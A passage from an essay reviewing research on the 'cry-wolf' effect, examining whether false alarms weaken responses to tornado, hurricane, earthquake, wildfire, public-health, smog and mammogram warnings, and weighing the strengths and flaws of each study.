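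Lim and colleagues studied a similar question but found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received significantly predicted whether survey respondents said they had acted on a tornado warning. People who *perceived* more false alarms were more likely to say they had acted. The odds were about 8% higher for every ten points on the perceived ratio.

Lim and colleagues' result wasn't statistically significant, but their study doesn't seem to have been too small to detect an effect. They analysed the surveys in two pairs. The margins of error allow for a drop in the odds of acting of at most 3% in one pair and 6% in the other for every ten-point rise in the actual false-alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues estimated an 18% drop, with a margin of error from about 6% to 29%. These ranges barely overlap, so the disagreement is probably not just chance.

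Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect their response to future warnings. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, but 44% agreed that they would be more critical and 38% that they would second-guess the warning. Some must have agreed with both kinds of statement. People also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. This suggests that few people resent a false tornado alarm, or at least that few say so in a survey.

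In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) tried to trace each step from a false alarm to a weaker response. They used a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions (described in a conference abstract by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013) and matched the answers to official records of warnings and tornadoes. They found that the errors people had actually experienced partly explained how accurate they thought the warnings were. People who thought the warnings less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to choose a protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. Tornadoes that struck without a warning hurt the Service's reputation too, so it can't protect its credibility just by issuing fewer warnings.

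Of the four accounts, Ripberger and colleagues' is the closest to the popular idea of crying wolf. However, an effect that passes through three steps can become very small. If a change of one standard deviation in each factor changed the next by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a respectable result in a survey, then a change of one standard deviation in actual errors would change intended responses by only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations. People also answered all the questions in a single survey, so someone who distrusts the government in general might call the warnings inaccurate and say they would ignore the next one, even if false alarms caused neither answer.

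### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio in the area | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio, and perceived frequency | Reported action in a storm a few weeks earlier | Less action where the actual ratio is higher; no effect of perception |
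| Ripberger and colleagues | Recorded errors and perceived accuracy | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Weaker response, by way of lower trust |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio, and perceived ratio | Remembered action after a past warning | No effect of the actual ratio; more action where the perceived ratio is higher |

Some of these results are compatible, because actual and perceived false-alarm ratios are so weakly related that one could affect behaviour while the other didn't. People can also say one thing about a hypothetical warning and do another in a real one, when they can look out of the window, call a relative or see a neighbour leaving.

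It is harder to explain how the *actual* false alarm ratio could affect people who don't know what it is. If false alarms reduce people's response by teaching them that warnings are unreliable, people in places with more false alarms should believe that they are common. Trainor and colleagues found that they didn't, and that people's beliefs about how common false alarms were made no difference to what they did. Someone who found sheltering tedious during several false alarms might still be slower to shelter again, without ever having thought about the forecasters' accuracy. People might also get used to the siren. But it's equally possible that the actual ratio is a stand-in for something else about the place or the storm.

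Lim and colleagues' results give some support to that suspicion. Simmons and Sutter compared areas across the country, and Trainor and colleagues' counties ranged from Mississippi to the Bronx. If regional differences in housing, terrain or storms produced those earlier results, the link should shrink or vanish when researchers compare similar places, as it did when Lim and colleagues compared people within the Southeast and allowed for differences between states.

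But their null result has weaknesses of its own. Most respondents lived in counties with very high false-alarm ratios, and people may not notice the difference between 85% and 100%. The average county had fewer than 13 warnings in five years, so one more or one fewer tornado would change its ratio by about eight points. Storm-based warnings often cover only part of a county, so two neighbours can have heard different sirens. These problems would all make a real effect harder to detect. Respondents were also recalling what they did after a past warning, perhaps years earlier, and may have remembered being more careful than they were.

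False alarms probably don't encourage people to shelter, despite the finding that people who perceive more of them are more likely to act. People who took shelter may simply be more likely to remember that no tornado came than people who slept through the warning. Some people may also give high answers to everything. People who rated alerts as more accurate were also more likely to say they had acted, with odds 17% to 19% higher for every ten points. Believing that warnings are accurate and believing that they are often false are unlikely to both make people act, so the same people may have chosen high numbers on both scales and answered yes when asked whether they had acted. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of Nebraska undergraduates, by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke, in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

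False alarms may well make some people less likely to shelter from a tornado, but the evidence for a large effect is weak. The strongest evidence for one comes from casualty records, which don't show how people behaved, and the most direct study of behaviour has a serious flaw. At least for tornadoes, the UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note for warning agencies (2023) is therefore too confident in saying that research has shown that a high false alarm ratio makes people less likely to act in advance over time.

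Following the same people over several years, as Trainor and colleagues recommend, would give better evidence. The change to smaller warning areas in 2007 also offers a natural experiment. People who lived far from most storms heard far fewer irrelevant warnings, while the quality of their houses and the local terrain stayed the same. If irrelevant warnings had made them less responsive, they should have become more likely to shelter in the years that followed.

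### People who stay put

Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* that hardly anyone had checked whether false alarms make people complacent, although forecasters and journalists often give this as the reason people fail to shelter. Three weeks after a pair of tornadoes killed 16 people in Georgia on 22 January 2017, two of them went there and interviewed 23 survivors in and around the worst-hit neighbourhoods. All but one had taken the threat seriously and acted on it. One man had measured the distance from his house to the trees beforehand to work out which room would be safest.

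The exception, whom the researchers call Frank, received the warning on his phone but stayed in his recliner while his wife sheltered in the hallway. He explained that he had received many tornado warnings before and that the tornadoes "have always gone around us". The tornado killed his next-door neighbour, and Frank said he would listen next time. Demuth and colleagues interpret his attitude as optimism bias, the belief that bad things are more likely to happen to other people, though it also closely resembles the cry-wolf effect. He doubted that the tornado would hit him, not that there was one. If earlier tornadoes had gone around his house, some of those warnings were hits in the official records, so eliminating false alarms might not have changed his mind.

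One woman in the study, Donna, had the opposite reaction. She lived in a manufactured home, which is factory-built and offers little protection from a tornado, and had spent the night "jumping in and out of the closet" as her phone gave one warning after another. In the morning her sister left, but Donna decided to stay and started cooking Sunday dinner. That afternoon she still acted on a warning that was specific and certain. When a television meteorologist told people in mobile homes that the tornado *would* hit, she turned off the oven, drove to a friend's brick house and urged her neighbours to leave too.

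Many of the others had nowhere safe to go. Most of the deaths were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. One couple held each other in a tiny hallway while the house shook, and afterwards the only safer place the wife could think of was a Walmart some distance away. In a survey that recorded only whether people had reached a safe shelter, such a couple would count as failing to comply.

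We can't tell from these interviews how common complacency is. The researchers could speak only to survivors, and people who ignored the warning may have been more likely to die. Survivors may also have remembered themselves as more alert than they were. Demuth and colleagues also used a broad definition of taking a threat seriously. They counted getting dressed, looking outside and praying as responses, so someone who spent ten minutes doubting the warning after a string of false alarms could still count as actively managing the risk.

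Their findings do suggest another explanation for some of the deaths in Simmons and Sutter's data. People in mobile homes are usually advised to leave for a sturdier building, which can mean driving through a storm rather than walking to a hallway, so false alarms might discourage them most. But they are also the most likely to die even when they follow a warning as well as they can. In places with many mobile homes, researchers who have only casualty records can't tell whether people died because false alarms had led them to ignore a warning or died despite trying to follow it.

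## Hurricane evacuations and earthquake alerts

If wasted effort makes people ignore later warnings, the effect should be clearer with hurricanes than with tornadoes. People who obey an evacuation order may have to board up the house, drive for hours and pay for several nights in a motel, only for the storm to turn away. Earthquake alerts, by contrast, reach phones seconds before the shaking, and someone who gets under a table for nothing loses very little.

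### Two false alarms in one summer

Hurricanes Bertha and Fran headed for South Carolina in July and September 1996, and the governor ordered nearly identical evacuations of the coast each time. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, researchers interviewed 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach at the entrances of supermarkets and discount stores. Dow and Cutter (1998) report the results in *Crying Wolf*.

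They found that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, while 76% had made the same choice both times. So about 21% stayed for Bertha but left for Fran, and only about 3% did the reverse. A wasted trip for Bertha in July could therefore have discouraged at most about 3% from leaving for Fran in September.

But Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden any drop in evacuations caused by the false alarm. A better test would compare these residents with people for whom Bertha had not been a false alarm. *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker, 1997) provides figures for that comparison, from telephone interviews with 815 people in the two states. Among those who had left for Bertha, 89% in South Carolina left again for Fran, compared with 91% in North Carolina, which Bertha had hit.

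The two groups had only about 126 and 160 evacuees, so the margin of error allows for a true difference of up to about nine percentage points, but not a large one. The comparison is also imperfect because nearly half the North Carolinians lived on beaches, where people have more reason to leave, and Fran hit their state too. Both facts should have widened the gap, so its small size is striking. On the other hand, Bertha was a fairly weak hurricane, and some North Carolinians may have come home thinking that they could have stayed, which could have narrowed the gap.

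Most people who stayed for Fran told Baker they felt safe where they were or didn't expect the storm to hit them. Fewer than 10% said they stayed because they had left unnecessarily before. In South Carolina, 66% of people who thought a 125 mph hurricane would make their home unsafe left for Fran, compared with 29% of those who thought their home would be safe.

Dow and Cutter asked people whether they would leave for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48% said it would depend, and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no blamed false alarms, though one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". Of the people who said no, 81% had stayed for both storms, so a wasted trip had not put them off.

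The two studies disagree about how much officials mattered. Dow's interviewees named the Weather Channel, a cable television station, as the most reliable source more than twice as often as the governor's office, and she concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. But Baker's South Carolina evacuees gave officials' advice or orders as a reason for leaving more often than any other (48%). Of those who understood that they *must* leave, 70% did, compared with 31% of those who heard nothing from officials. People who leave may be more likely to remember an order, and people can also obey a governor while trusting television more. Dow and Cutter had no survey from before the storms, so they couldn't tell whether false alarms had damaged officials' reputation or viewers preferred the newer source.

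Evacuation rates in 1996 were low compared with the 90% to 95% that Sorensen and Mileti reported for high-risk areas in a 1988 review, which Dow cites. Much of the difference probably comes from who was sampled, since 87% of people on North Carolina's beaches, the most dangerous area Baker studied there, evacuated for Hurricane Fran.

### Six storms in four years

Two false alarms may be too few to wear out people's patience, but Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, had several more. In *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, Dow and Cutter (2000) followed 123 of the county's residents through six storms that narrowly missed the state.

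| Storm | Date | Highest wind speed (mph) | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

The share of people who left roughly followed wind speed. It didn't fall from storm to storm, as we would expect if each miss had made people less willing to go. Bertha and Bonnie had the same highest wind speed, and residents had been through two false alarms between the start of Bertha and the start of Bonnie, but slightly more people left for Bonnie.

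The low figure for Irene may be a sign that people are less willing to evacuate after a false alarm that caused hardship. During the Floyd evacuation, some drivers took over 15 hours to cover 100 miles. A month later, only 7% left for Irene, compared with 17% for Dennis, which had been slightly weaker. But the difference amounts to about a dozen people, and officials may have asked fewer people to leave for Irene.

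The 123 residents had volunteered for a follow-up survey and were probably more worried about hurricanes than their neighbours. Dow and Cutter telephoned a random sample of coastal residents and found that 64% had left for Floyd (62% in Horry County), still the highest rate for the state's coast since Hurricane Hugo in 1989. In both surveys, more than 80% of people said that evacuating had been the right response, even though the storm had missed and the governor had apologised for the traffic.

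Some people are reluctant to evacuate regardless of how many false alarms they have had. *Attitudes hamper hurricane evacuations* (2012) describes a later survey by Cutter's university in which 61% of coastal South Carolinians said they wouldn't leave for a Category 1 or 2 hurricane, the two weakest of five classes. This is close to the share who had stayed for Bertha, a Category 2 storm, in the three studies from the 1990s (58% to 66%). The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is imprecise, but there is no sign that reluctance had grown much in 16 years. That reluctance is still dangerous, because the 2012 finding held even for people in areas where a hurricane would probably cause deadly flooding from the sea.

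### Lucky escapes

A hurricane that turns away is a near miss as well as a false alarm, and near misses can make people less careful even if they trust the forecasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, asked people to respond to hypothetical threats. Those who knew of earlier near misses thought the risk was lower and took less protective action. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

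Suppose forecasters correctly say that each of four storms has a 30% chance of hitting a town. The first three miss, which would not be unusual, and the fourth still has a 30% chance of hitting. A resident may accept that figure and think the forecasters are excellent, but feel that 30% is nothing to worry about because three storms with the same odds have missed her town.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen. Seeing it as a disaster that *almost* happened can have the opposite effect. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, explains that the researchers call the first reading "resilient" (good preparation prevented the accident) and the second "vulnerable" (luck prevented it). The same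 event can support either reading, but people are much more likely to find a near miss reassuring than alarming.

Researchers who see people respond less after a false alarm therefore can't assume that those people distrust the warner. Frank, the Georgia man in the recliner, may not have distrusted the forecasters. Researchers could check by asking people how likely they think the forecast event is, as well as what they would do about it. More accurate forecasts might win back people who distrust the forecasters, but they wouldn't help someone who believes the forecast and feels lucky. Officials might do better to show that person a map of the streets that would have flooded if the storm had turned a few hours later.

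The experiments seem to conflict with what happened in Horry County, where people who had lived through several real near misses left in large numbers for Floyd. One explanation is that people respond differently to hypothetical storms than to real ones. Another is that near misses matter most when the decision to evacuate is close. Few people would need to think hard about leaving for a storm with 155 mph winds, but memories of earlier near misses could easily sway their decision about a weaker one.

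### Seconds of warning

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, stronger ones. Google's alert system uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect the first waves near the source, then alerts phones farther away before the strong waves arrive. Unlike predictions of earthquakes or eruptions made weeks or months ahead, these alerts go out after an earthquake has begun, so people find out almost at once whether the alert was right.

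On 23 April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck beneath the Sea of Marmara in Turkey, and Android's alert system sent warnings to more than 16 million phones. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to a short survey that came with the alert. Among people who had felt no shaking, 398 said they would trust the alerts less in future, more than would be expected if shaking made no difference. But 1,022 said the experience hadn't affected their trust.

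Across all respondents, Mousavi and colleagues found a very weak link between shaking and trust. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04. It was 0.21 for the link between trust and the timing of the alert. People whose alert came only after the shaking were the most likely to say they would trust the system less. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because among the countries compared, American users were the least likely to say an alert had raised their trust, although they were the most likely to have received it before the shaking.

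People chose whether to answer the survey, Google paid for the study, and nearly all of the researchers work there. The survey also measured what people said about trust, not what they did at the next alert. More importantly, these were not false alarms in the usual sense, because there had been a large earthquake, and anyone who hadn't felt it could learn about it from the news or a relative. They were more like coastal residents who watch a hurricane pass offshore than residents of Carnation who hear a broken siren.

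Missed and late alerts seem to bother people more. In *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026), Wang, Mousavi and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to classify 511 posts on X about the alerts. Only 35 were negative about the system. Four complained that the warning was too short, and the rest came from people who had expected an alert but not received one. The sample wouldn't include people who decided to ignore future alerts without posting about it.

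On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted over a million people. This was the country's first public earthquake alert, and a false alarm should reduce trust most when people have no experience of the source.

For *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had received the alert and some who lived outside the area. Respondents were still largely motivated to follow earthquake alerts and were fairly tolerant of false ones. Most also wanted alerts for earthquakes strong enough to feel but too weak to do damage. However, the survey measured attitudes after a single false alarm, and Israelis had by then spent a year receiving missile alerts almost daily. They may have been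 unusually used to interruptions, or have judged the earthquake system by their experience of missile alerts.

An earthquake alert disrupts people only a little, but it may lead some of them to hurt themselves. At least 359 people in Istanbul were injured in the 2025 earthquake, mostly through panic rather than damage to buildings, though nobody has shown that the alerts contributed. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* uses records of people who hurt themselves during missile attacks in Israel to estimate how many injuries needless earthquake alerts might cause. Waiting for more data before sending an alert would prevent some of these injuries, but it would also delay the alerts that people need.

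### Many alerts for one fire

People can also respond less to later alerts when the danger is real. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used anonymous records from about 580,000 phones to count how many were connected to each mast during the wildfires that killed 137 people around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. Officials sent the first evacuation alert at 16:45 on 2 February, and within an hour and a half the number of connected phones had fallen by over 80% in some areas. The first alert the next morning had no visible effect.

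Elejalde and colleagues suggest that this was alert fatigue. False alarms are an unlikely cause, since the fire was real, but there are explanations other than fatigue. The people most willing to leave may already have gone, and others could see for themselves where the fire was. The response was also weak in communities that officials first alerted on the second day, where residents may have heard about the earlier alerts but can't have grown tired of receiving them. People in richer areas still responded on the second day, when phone counts there fell to about 40% below normal.

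It's also unclear how much of the first day's drop was evacuation. Connections fell steeply even in places that officials hadn't warned, by roughly 64% in poorer areas and 90% in richer ones, and the overall count returned to normal by about midnight. People may have fled without being told to and come back quickly, but a power cut or a damaged mast would also make phones disappear from the records and then reappear.

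### Which false alarms people forgive

People seem fairly tolerant of both false hurricane alarms and false earthquake alerts, even though a needless evacuation costs them more than a needless earthquake alert. One reason may be that with hurricanes and most earthquake alerts, people can see the danger was real. South Carolinians could watch on television as each storm approached and turned north. In Turkey, people who had felt even weak shaking were less likely than expected to say they would lose trust in the alerts. This may also be why Yagoda-Biran and colleagues found significantly less tolerance for false earthquake alerts than for false missile alerts. Israelis had plenty of recent proof that missiles were real, but the first earthquake alert they received was for an earthquake that didn't happen.

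It also helps if people can check a warning for themselves. Hurricanes usually give them days to do so, and many of Dow's interviewees used the time to compare forecasts and decide whether their own house was at risk. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, *From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025) found that residents most trusted Watch Duty, an app that kept an updated map of the fires. Officials had accidentally sent one evacuation alert to all of Los Angeles County, but this had little effect on trust in the official phone alerts. The angriest people were those who had to evacuate and got their alert late or not at all. With fires burning nearby, residents may have been willing to accept a mistaken alert if it meant being told in time.

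Earthquake alerts leave no time for checking, so people have to decide in advance whether to trust them. The ease of responding probably does matter here, because someone who doubts the alert can still get under a table just in case, while a coastal resident who doubts a hurricane warning has no equally easy way to evacuate.

Politicians may be less forgiving than the public. In December 2025, the US Geological Survey's warning system sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, that did not happen. People hundreds of miles away received the alert on their phones, and the agency removed the report from its website moments later. Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that California lawmakers were demanding an explanation within about a week. An agency that expects to be questioned after every false alarm has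 a reason to send fewer alerts than the public would want.

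## Public health alerts

"Alert fatigue" is a common complaint in health care, but people use the term for different problems. Some are false alarms, as when a screening test suggests that a healthy woman has cancer, or a government orders vaccine for a pandemic that turns out to be mild. Another is the number of alerts. A doctor may receive so many bulletins that they blur together, even if each one is accurate.

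### Too many messages

Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, ran a trial in King County, Washington. They randomly assigned 528 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians to get public health messages by email, fax or text, or to get none. They sent a message about every three months, and an interviewer telephoned five to ten days later to ask what it had been about. If people named the wrong topic, the interviewer asked whether they remembered the real one, and also asked about an invented one to catch those who would say yes to anything. Of the people who recognised the real topic when prompted, 28% also said they remembered the invented one.

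The researchers then counted how many other messages the local health department had emailed each clinician around the same time. Each additional message per week lowered the odds of recalling the trial's message by 41% (margin of error 13% to 61%). For a clinician with a 60% chance of recalling it, that would reduce the chance to 47%. An extra message a week is a large increase, since the average clinician was getting about one every five weeks.

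Baseman and colleagues randomised how the messages arrived, but not how many other messages clinicians got. Only 24% of the clinicians subscribed to the department's email lists, so the result depends heavily on comparing subscribers with everyone else, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Subscribers also had more messages to mix up, and a doctor who had read two bulletins might describe the wrong one to the interviewer but still know what to do about each. The trial didn't measure whether anyone acted on a message.

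South Koreans received far more alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to The Korea Times (2023), central and local governments sent over 145,000 texts about the virus from 2020 to 2022, including 10,490 in December 2020. Many went to only one area, but the city of Gwangju still received 1,534 alerts in 45 weeks, or nearly five a day.

Yeon, Kwak and Chung (2022), in *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea*, sorted 41,569 of these texts into two groups. "Warnings" reported new cases nearby and the places patients had visited, while "guidance" gave general advice such as wearing a mask. The researchers compared the number of texts each week with mobile phone data on foot traffic. In four of the five cities, fewer people went out in weeks with more warnings. The exception was Daegu, where a large early outbreak left officials unable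 to trace cases and send warnings about them. Guidance had no significant link with foot traffic in any of the five cities.

Yeon and colleagues think that repetition had made the guidance less effective. But people can follow a reminder to wear a mask and still go out, so foot traffic is a poor test of whether they complied. The result for warnings is also uncertain, because officials sent more of them when there were more cases, and people may have stayed in because of the cases. In Sejong, warnings and cases rose and fell together so closely (a correlation of 0.90) that nobody could separate their effects. Ulsan is more informative because the correlation there was only 0.40. Foot traffic in Ulsan followed the warnings more closely than the cases.

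So Koreans may well have kept responding to local warnings through most of 2020, despite the number of alerts. Yeon and colleagues add that the effect seemed to weaken over time, but they didn't test this, and their data end in December 2020. An earlier survey by Lee and You (2021), *Effects of COVID-19 Emergency Alert Text Messages on Practicing Preventive Behaviors*, found that 49% of 990 people always read the texts and followed the links. These readers reported taking more precautions, but cautious people would do that even if the texts didn't influence them. The survey took place in March 2020, before most of the texts had gone out.

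Korean news media called the public's growing distrust of the alert texts a cry-wolf effect. *The implication of frequency of the Korean Public Alert Service (KPAS)*, which analyses an online survey, rejects that label because distrust was related to how frequent the alerts were. That would make the distrust a case of warning fatigue instead. However, people who already disliked the alerts may have been more inclined to find them too frequent.

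Fatigue can also come from the crisis itself rather than from alerts. *Korean and Chinese citizens' pandemic fatigue and related factors* found that people in both countries were tired of the pandemic, especially of discussing it and seeing it in the media. Those who felt able to protect themselves were less fatigued by it. A researcher who saw Koreans ignoring alert texts in 2022 would have to determine whether they were tired of the texts or of the pandemic.

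### Smog alerts two days running

In *Days of Haze* (2009), Joshua Graff Zivin and Matthew Neidell compared smog alerts in southern California with daily attendance at two outdoor attractions, the Los Angeles Zoo and the Griffith Park Observatory. Attendance fell when officials issued an alert. When they issued alerts on two successive days, most of the drop had disappeared by the second day.

People probably hadn't stopped trusting the alerts overnight. Ozone, the main pollutant in this kind of smog, is colourless, so a family that stayed at home on Saturday couldn't easily tell whether that day's forecast had been right. People also usually need more than one repetition to get used to a signal.

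Graff Zivin and Neidell favour another explanation, which is that avoiding the smog gets harder each day. The family can easily move its trip to the zoo from Saturday to Sunday. If there is another alert on Sunday, postponing again is harder because the children have already waited a day, school starts on Monday, and visiting relatives may be about to fly home. The parents may believe the second alert as firmly as the first and still go.

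This differs somewhat from learning from a false alarm that acting was useless, because the family has learned nothing new about smog or forecasters and has only run out of convenient alternatives. If that explains its weaker response, the response should recover after a few days of clean air and a chance to go out, whereas distrust should last longer. An indoor attraction might help this family more than a better forecast would.

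### False alarms about one's own body

Cancer screening allows a much better test of the cry-wolf effect than most warnings do, because each woman gets her own result, doctors usually find out whether it was right, and medical records show whether she came back for screening. A false positive is an abnormal result followed by further tests that find no cancer.

About 10% of American mammograms lead to a recall for more tests, and only about 7% of those recalls end in a cancer diagnosis, according to Winstead's *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After False-Positive Mammogram Results*, an article for the US National Cancer Institute. The false alarm ratio is therefore about 93%. More than half of women who have a mammogram every year for ten years will get at least one false positive.

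Miglioretti and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography*, followed about a million American women through 3.5 million mammograms between 2005 and 2017 and checked whether each woman had another routine mammogram 9 to 30 months later. The table gives their results. The unadjusted return rates are from AuntMinnie's *Women less likely to return to mammo after false-positive results*, and the last column adjusts for age, race, ethnicity, time since the previous mammogram and place.

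| Result | Share who returned | Adjusted difference from a normal result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.9% | |
| False positive, extra images only | 72.4% | 1.9 points lower |
| False positive, repeat mammogram in six months | 54.7% | 15.9 points lower |
| False positive, biopsy | 61.0% | 10.0 points lower |

Women who needed only extra images were almost as likely to return as women with a normal result. This fits better with the idea that a false alarm discourages people in proportion to the trouble it causes them than with the idea that women stayed away because they had concluded that mammograms were unreliable. If they had, the three kinds of false positive should have had fairly similar effects, since the mammogram was equally wrong in each case. Jennifer Croswell, a screening specialist at the National Cancer Institute, suggested to Winstead that some women find the experience too unpleasant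 to risk again, even though they know screening might find a cancer early. But Miglioretti and colleagues didn't ask women why they stopped.

Being told to come back in six months put women off routine screening more than a biopsy did, though the researchers had expected the biopsy, the most invasive follow-up, to put them off most. A biopsy usually settles whether a woman has cancer, while a woman who has to come back in six months spends that time wondering. She may then have to return six months after that, and again a year later. Of the women whose doctors recommended a six-month repeat after two consecutive screenings, only 56% came back to routine screening.

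Those follow-up visits also make the result harder to interpret. A woman who has mammograms 6, 12 and 24 months after her false positive has little reason to book a routine one as well, and the researchers could count her as not returning even though her doctors were watching her more closely than before. Miglioretti told AuntMinnie that this group was still the least likely to return when her team followed them for five years, so the extra visits probably aren't the whole explanation.

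In the Netherlands, women who switch to hospital mammograms may account for much of the apparent drop in screening after a false positive. Voogd, Molnar and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, followed nearly 13,000 Dutch women for three years after a false positive. Only 81% returned to the screening programme, but 91% had a mammogram either there or at a hospital. Women who'd had a surgical biopsy were the least likely to return to the programme (70%, compared with 84% of those who'd had only extra images), but with hospital mammograms included, their figure was the higher of the two, at 94% compared with 91%. The study had no comparison group of women with normal results, so it couldn't measure the total effect of a false positive. But it does show that researchers who count only returns to the programme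 could mistake a change of clinic for a loss of trust.

They also found that 78% of women returned after a false positive at their first screening, compared with 83% of those who got one at a later screening. The gap remained when they included hospital mammograms. Newcomers should learn more from a false alarm, but women at a second or later screening have also already shown that they come back. Habit matters a lot too. Among women with a record of earlier invitations, 84% of those who had never missed a screening returned after a false positive, compared with only 50% of those who had missed two or more.

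Older research found the opposite for American women. *The Long-Term Effects of False-Positive Mammograms* (Brewer, Salz and Lillie, 2007) combined 12 studies of whether women returned for screening. American women were 7% more likely to return after a false positive than after a normal result. Canadian women were 37% less likely to return, and in Europe there was no clear difference. Brewer and colleagues suggest that a false positive can make a woman more worried about cancer, and so more careful about screening. In several of the studies they reviewed, women who had had a false positive also examined their own breasts more often.

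Brewer's and Miglioretti's results conflict partly because the researchers counted different women. Brewer and colleagues left out women whose only follow-up was an early repeat mammogram, except in two studies that didn't separate them, and Miglioretti's team found the largest drop among women with a six-month repeat. This doesn't explain the whole conflict, because Miglioretti and colleagues found a small drop even among women who had only extra images. Their study deserves more weight because it is more recent and much larger than the five American studies that Brewer and colleagues combined. Still, most women in every group came back, although the false alarm ratio was higher than that of tornado warnings.

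Women who have had a false positive are right to return for breast cancer screening. Screening can save lives, and these women are more likely than others to develop breast cancer later, so an abnormal result is a sign of higher risk even after a doctor has ruled out cancer.

Mass testing for COVID-19 produced similar false alarms. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* (Skittrall, Fortune and colleagues, 2020) estimated that testing 100,000 people in Britain in late June 2020, when infections were rare, would give 2 true positives and 50 false ones. That estimate depends on a false-positive rate of 1 in 2,000 uninfected people. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, about 10 of the same 52 positives would be false and 42 would be true.

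Skittrall and colleagues warned that people who isolate because of a false positive may eventually stop responding to alarms, like Aesop's villagers. They had no data on whether anyone with a false positive was less willing to isolate the next time. People may not have known their result was false, because someone who tests positive and never feels ill can't tell a false positive from an infection without symptoms unless a laboratory repeats the test.

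### Outbreaks milder than feared

In early 1976 a swine flu virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists feared it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans were vaccinated that autumn, but the virus caused no outbreak beyond Fort Dix. In December the government suspended the campaign because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

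Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They found that the scientific advisers thought a pandemic was possible but not likely, and that nobody had given the politicians a figure for the odds. They also criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread.

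The affair is plausibly one reason for later American distrust of flu vaccines, as people often claim, but the claim rests more on press coverage and recollection than on surveys from before and after. Even a clear fall in trust would be hard to attribute to a cry-wolf effect, since people might have refused the next flu vaccine because this one had harmed some recipients, not because the pandemic never came.

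The pandemic did come in 2009, when a new H1N1 flu virus spread around the world within weeks. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. By August 2010 it had counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, far fewer than many people had feared. Several European governments had millions of vaccine doses they didn't need.

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the 2009 swine flu outbreak a "false pandemic" and accused drug companies of influencing the WHO. In June 2010 the assembly criticised the waste of public money and the unjustified fear. That month Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ that some experts who had helped write the WHO's pandemic flu guidance had received money from companies that stood to profit from it.

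Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions. The WHO also argued that "pandemic" describes how widely a disease spreads, and that it had told the public from the start that most cases were mild. Critics answered that until May 2009 one of its web pages had described a pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths. In 2011 an independent committee chaired by Fineberg, who had reviewed the 1976 affair, found no evidence of wrongdoing by the WHO. But it faulted the WHO for having no consistent way of describing severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

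The declaration was therefore a hit as a warning of worldwide spread but a false alarm as a warning of catastrophe, which is probably what most people expected when they heard the word "pandemic". The confirmed deaths also made the outbreak look milder than it was, because most people who die of flu never have a laboratory test. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, roughly 15 times the confirmed number, but by then the argument over whether the threat had been exaggerated had largely ended. Where vaccines or school closures had prevented some deaths, a low count is also weak evidence that the warning was excessive.

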